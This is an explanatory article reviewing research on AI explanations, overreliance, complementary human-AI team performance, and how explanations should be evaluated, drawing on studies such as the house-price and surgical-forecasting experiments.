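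This may explain why the highlighted words failed. A biography can mention both "students" and "research", and seeing these words in colour does not show whether its subject teaches at a school or a university. The gendered words made it easy to check that the AI was using gender, and Schoeffer and colleagues suggested that this was why people overrode it more. But to find the incorrect recommendations, people needed to check something else.

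Explanations can make people more accurate without reducing overreliance. In a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, explanations greatly improved people's accuracy at detecting deception. But if an AI is usually right, people can become more accurate by accepting more of its advice, including the wrong advice. Researchers therefore have to count separately how often people follow incorrect recommendations.

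Fluent explanations from language models may make people less inclined to check the output. The trade publication iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a paper in which narrative explanations suppressed "productive overrides", cases where people correctly reject a flawed recommendation. According to the researchers, people relied on the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. A well-written paragraph about a business decision may offer nothing to verify, unlike the route through a maze, which anyone can trace.

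### Preventing pitfalls

The organizers of MIRAGE (*Misleading Impacts Resulting from AI Generated Explanations*) scheduled a full-day workshop on this problem for 23 March 2026 at IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces, in Paphos, Cyprus. They adopted the distinction between dark patterns and explainability pitfalls, and invited case studies, ways to detect both, and evidence of explanations that had no effect. They also wanted to turn a classification of pitfalls into prompt cards for designers.

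In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, a paper for MIRAGE, Anik and Bunt (2026) argued that designers should look for pitfalls before they build an explanation. They based part of their argument on their own study of 32 people, who read either short or detailed explanations of the data behind an AI system. The detailed version took more mental effort, but it succeeded on the usual measures, since people preferred it and felt that they trusted and understood the system better.

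Anik and Bunt were less sure, because people can feel that they understand a system without understanding it. They also asked participants to list the system's strengths and weaknesses, but considered this a poor test of understanding, since people could reach different and equally defensible conclusions from the same information. The study suggests a risk of false confidence but does not show that anyone was overconfident, and its participants made no consequential decisions.

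They proposed adding warning labels to explanations, for example one stating that a description of the training data is useful for judging the data's coverage but cannot confirm that an individual prediction is correct or fair. An explanation should also offer at least one suitable next step, such as inspecting part of the data, reporting a concern or passing the case to a person. Teams within organizations could audit explanations under conditions like time pressure and record what they learn in a shared registry of pitfalls. Anik and Bunt recommended evaluating explanations by comparing people's confidence with their actual understanding.

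The paper did not test these measures. Warning labels give people more to read, and a company could use them for ethics washing as easily as it could use the explanations. Next steps look more promising given the maze experiments, if they make a recommendation easier to check. The registry would depend on companies recording their own failures, and those that put adoption first have little reason to do so.

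*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes a more specific remedy, a second explanation that corrects the mistakes people are likely to make when they read the first. In the professor and teacher task, for example, designers could add a note beside the task-relevant words explaining that the model still mislabels women professors more often than men. They would first need to know how people misread the highlighting, and in this case it took an experiment to find out.

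## Whether explanations improve decisions, and how to test them

In the professor and teacher experiment, people who checked the AI's recommendations were about as accurate as the AI alone. Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) noted in their workshop paper, *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, that in most studies people decide better with an AI and its explanations than on their own, but often worse than the AI alone. They thought researchers had concentrated on designing explanations and neglected the more basic question of whether the person has anything to add.

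### Complementary team performance

A person and an AI achieve complementary team performance when their joint error is lower than both the person's error alone and the AI's error alone.

Suppose a doctor and an AI examine the same 100 scans. Working separately, the doctor misreads 20 and the AI misreads 12, including 5 that both misread. If the doctor makes 15 errors with the AI's advice, the advice has helped, but the hospital would make fewer errors by using the AI alone. If the doctor makes 9 errors with the advice, the two together do better than either alone, which is called complementary team performance. A doctor who always knew which of the two answers to believe would make only 5 errors, on the scans that both misread.

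Now suppose the doctor misreads all 12 of the scans that the AI misreads, and 8 others. By choosing between the two answers, the doctor can at best match the AI, however good its explanations are. This is why Hemmer and colleagues claim that explanations cannot produce complementarity unless the potential for it already exists. They call this potential a "fundamental prerequisite" in their abstract, but later write only that it "might constitute a requirement".

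### The house-price experiment

One source of potential is information that the person has and the AI lacks. To test this, Hemmer and colleagues trained a simple model to predict house prices from the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but withheld the photograph of each house from it. They recruited 120 people online, excluded those who gave impossible or extreme prices, and analysed the answers of the remaining 101.

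All participants saw the facts the model used, and 48 of them also saw the photographs. For each of 15 houses, they first estimated the price themselves. They then saw the AI's prediction, with a range showing its uncertainty, and adjusted the prediction as they thought best.

| Average error | Without photo (53 people) | With photo (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
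| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person and AI together | $160,095 | $148,009 |

With the photographs, people and the AI together had an average error about 9% lower than the AI's alone, which meets the condition for complementary team performance. Without them, the improvement was about $3,000 and not statistically significant.

The experiment supports the idea that people can use extra information to correct an AI, but it did not test explanations, because the only aid was the uncertainty range. It also did not test people who had nothing to add to the AI's estimate, since even those without photographs were sometimes closer to the right price than the AI was. All participants priced the same 15 houses, so the size of the benefit may depend on how much the photographs of those houses revealed.

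Hemmer and colleagues suggested two ways explanations and extra information might work together. Extra information might make people think harder about an explanation. An explanation could also show whether the AI had already accounted for something the person noticed. For example, someone who lowers the predicted price because a house is small will count its size twice if the prediction already reflects it.

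### The 2025 journal article

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports the house-price experiment again, with the same participants and errors, so it is not a replication. It adds a way to measure a team's potential and actual gains.

The article divides the potential into two parts. The "inherent" part is what the team would gain by using the weaker member's answer whenever that answer is better. In the invented hospital, this is the 7 scans that the AI misreads and the doctor reads correctly. The "collaborative" part is the error that would still remain, here the 5 scans that both misread. The team can reduce it only by reaching an answer that neither had alone.

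In the house-price experiment, the photographs raised the inherent potential from $42,995 to $61,970 per house. People also used more of that potential, 45% with photographs compared with 34% without. But they made some other predictions worse, which reduced the benefit by about $12,800 per house with photographs and $11,500 without.

The inherent potential is probably higher than anyone could achieve. A person whose guesses are partly random will sometimes be closer to the right price than the AI by luck, and the calculation counts every such case as potential. Nobody could take advantage of those guesses without knowing in advance which ones they were.

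The collaborative part also qualifies the claim about explanations. In the article's hypothetical example, a radiologist suspects a malignant cancer and the AI finds no cancer. If the radiologist learns which regions of the scan the AI relied on, the two may arrive at the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. An explanation could therefore help even when both first answers are wrong. The radiologist would still need the expertise to use the explanation, so a weaker form of the claim still holds.

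The article's second experiment tested differences in ability, another source of potential. The 144 participants classified 15 distorted images of things such as dogs and cars, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI that saw the same images. One group worked with an ordinary model, and the other with a model trained to do well on images that people find hard. The researchers chose the images so that each model got 4 of the 15 wrong.

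People working alone misclassified about 30% of the images. Their error rate fell to 24.7% when they worked with the ordinary model and to 14.6% with the complementary one, although the two models were equally accurate. Both human-AI teams made fewer errors than their model did alone, so people do not need information the model lacks to improve on it.

However, the complementary model was wrong on 33.75% of the full set of test images, compared with 26.66% for the ordinary model. A company that chose the more accurate model might therefore end up with a worse human-AI team. But the complementary model would be a bad choice for a company whose staff accept whatever the AI suggests.

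Hemmer and colleagues presented choosing a suitable team as an alternative to improving explanations. They acknowledged that their laboratory tasks left out influences such as time pressure and motivation. Their participants also answered before seeing the AI's answer, which many workplaces do not require.

### Explanations for surgical planning

*Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* reports an experiment with healthcare professionals on forecasting how long operations will take. It tested the combination that the house-price experiment had left out. Hospitals use these forecasts to schedule staff and operating rooms. Physicians usually make the final decision, partly because they may have information about a case that the AI lacks.

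Some participants saw only the AI's forecasts, and others also saw explanations. In each case, the researchers compared a setting where the AI had the same information as the person with one where it had less. Participants trusted the AI less when it had less information. Explanations increased their trust in both settings but did not consistently make the forecasts more accurate.

A person who knows more than the AI needs an explanation that helps them decide when their own knowledge should override the forecast. A list of the factors behind a forecast may make this harder, because it can look complete even to a surgeon who knows of a complication that the AI has no data about. It is reasonable to trust an AI less when it lacks relevant information, and an explanation that restores trust without supplying that information may do harm.

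### What the organizers found lacking

If the surgery researchers had measured only trust, the explanations would have looked successful. Ehsan and colleagues raised this problem of choosing what to measure in their 2022 workshop proposal. They cited a review that divided existing evaluation methods into subjective ones, such as interviews and surveys, and objective ones, such as how well people perform a task or predict the model's output.

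They also discussed the "explanation satisfaction scale", a questionnaire that Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its eight items cover matters such as understanding, satisfaction, accuracy and trust. The organizers thought future methods would have to represent the who, why, where and when of an explanation better than such tools do. For instance, a loan officer and a rejected applicant might both rate an explanation highly on the scale, although the applicant still cannot tell whether there are grounds for an appeal.

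The same concern made the organizers wary of a single standard metric. Since explanations depend on their context, a measure that suits one setting may be misleading in another. Speed could be a sensible measure for a driver who has to take the wheel, but a poor one for an auditor looking for discrimination. The proposal did not argue this in detail, and it also called for transferable evaluation methods, so the organizers did not reject common methods altogether.

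*Explanations as Dialogues* cites some evidence for this concern, from research in which explanations that did well on fidelity benchmarks often failed to help people make good decisions.

### The case for testing properties

Beckh, Müller and Rüping (2022) had more confidence in standard tests. In their workshop paper, *A Quantitative Human-Grounded Evaluation Process for Explainable ML*, they objected that researchers often evaluated explanations with a few hand-picked examples. In the version published that October, they cited a review of more than 300 machine learning papers, in which about 30% of evaluations were anecdotal and only about 20% involved users.

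They proposed testing explanations for stated properties, much as software engineers test a program against its requirements, and divided the properties into two groups.

| Property | What it describes |
|---|---|
| **Independent of the user** | |
| Faithfulness | How accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Consistency | Whether the method gives the same explanation each time |
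| Continuity | Whether similar inputs receive similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | Whether it answers "why not?" and "what if?" questions |
| Confidence | Whether it includes information about probability |
| **Dependent on the user** | |
| Compactness | How large the explanation is |
| Usability | How far it satisfies users and helps them reach their goals |
| Plausibility | How convincing users find it |

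The first group is meant to ensure that the explanation reflects the model's true behaviour. Beckh and colleagues call this "trustworthiness", though it doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts the explanation. The second group measures how easy the explanation is to understand.

The order of the tests is central to the proposal. Developers first interview users about their goals and questions, list the requirements and choose an explanation method. They then test the properties that do not depend on the user. If the explanation misrepresents the model, they choose another method and repeat these tests. They test whether users can understand the explanation only after it passes. If users cannot, the developers revise the requirements and the explanation and repeat the first group of tests.

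The repetition is necessary because making an explanation easier can make it less accurate. In one example, a system highlights the words that led it to judge a restaurant review, including "delicious" and "fair". A user wants something shorter, so the developers stop highlighting "fair", which makes the explanation less complete. Beckh and colleagues also considered a slider that lets users choose how much to see, but warned that people might stop at whichever version matched what they already believed about the model.

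Some tests of the second group need no new user study. For a system that highlights words, developers could check that it does not pick out uninformative ones such as "the", or compare its highlights with examples that people have already verified. But a surprising result doesn't always mean the explanation is bad. If a model relies on the word "the", a faithful explanation should show it, and the fault is in the model.

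### How far the two positions differ

The two positions overlap. Beckh and colleagues begin with user interviews and accept that the relevant properties vary between applications. But they want standard tests that software could run automatically, whereas the organizers worried about what such standards would miss.

Beckh and colleagues have the stronger case on fidelity. Whether an explanation reflects the model does not depend on who reads it, and a standard test would make it harder for a company to dismiss a bad result by claiming that its users are different. Testing fidelity first also prevents a false explanation from passing because it is popular. Beckh and colleagues suggested that developers might be unable to trade fidelity for simplicity in certification or a legal dispute.

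The organizers have the stronger case on usefulness. The accurate highlighting in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment did not help people find the AI's mistakes, and only a test of their decisions could have revealed this. The second group of properties allows for such a test, under usability, but Beckh and colleagues call usability the most elusive of the three and admit that user studies are slow and expensive. They did not try their process on a working system, so it is unclear how often developers would get as far as measuring decisions.

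Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) took a middle position, agreeing that the field lacked standard human-centered procedures but criticizing existing evaluations for not treating an explanation's effects on people as a complex user experience. They adapted a framework for evaluating recommender systems, such as those that suggest films or products, to link the properties of explanations to one another and to ways of measuring them.

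Complementary team performance suggests another compromise. Researchers in any field can report the errors of the person, the AI and the two together, using a measure of error that suits the task. A hospital might give more weight to missed cancers than to false alarms, and a bank might also compare error rates between groups of applicants. To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers would need to test the same team with and without it. This approach would not suit every purpose, because some people, such as an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, are not trying to outperform the AI.

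### Explaining the system or its relevance

Koch and Fortes Rey describe a difference in purpose that also affects what evaluators should test. They probably presented their position paper at this workshop, since they address the "HCxAI community" in it, but the publication record of Koch's laboratory gives the venue only as CHI 2022.

*Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI* uses the example of an online store that recommends a product. An ordinary XAI explanation might cite the customer's device, previous purchases and visits to other websites as the basis for the recommendation. A human-centered one might describe how the product fits the current search, works with something the customer already owns, or compares with the alternatives. The first kind helps specialists find errors and biases, while the second helps customers decide what to buy.

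Koch and Fortes Rey wanted systems to offer both, and argued that designers should decide early what an explanation is for so that they can collect the right data. Their prototype was a mobile app that changes the style of text according to how the user gestures while typing. It can show which features of a gesture it used, such as speed, and suggest other gestures that would produce the effect the user wants. They had not yet evaluated this early prototype.

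The store's two explanations would need different tests. Evaluators could check the first against the model. The second could accurately describe the product even if the model had used none of that information, so evaluators would have to check it against the facts about the product and test whether it helped customers choose better. Without those checks, a human-centered explanation in a store could be hard to distinguish from advertising.
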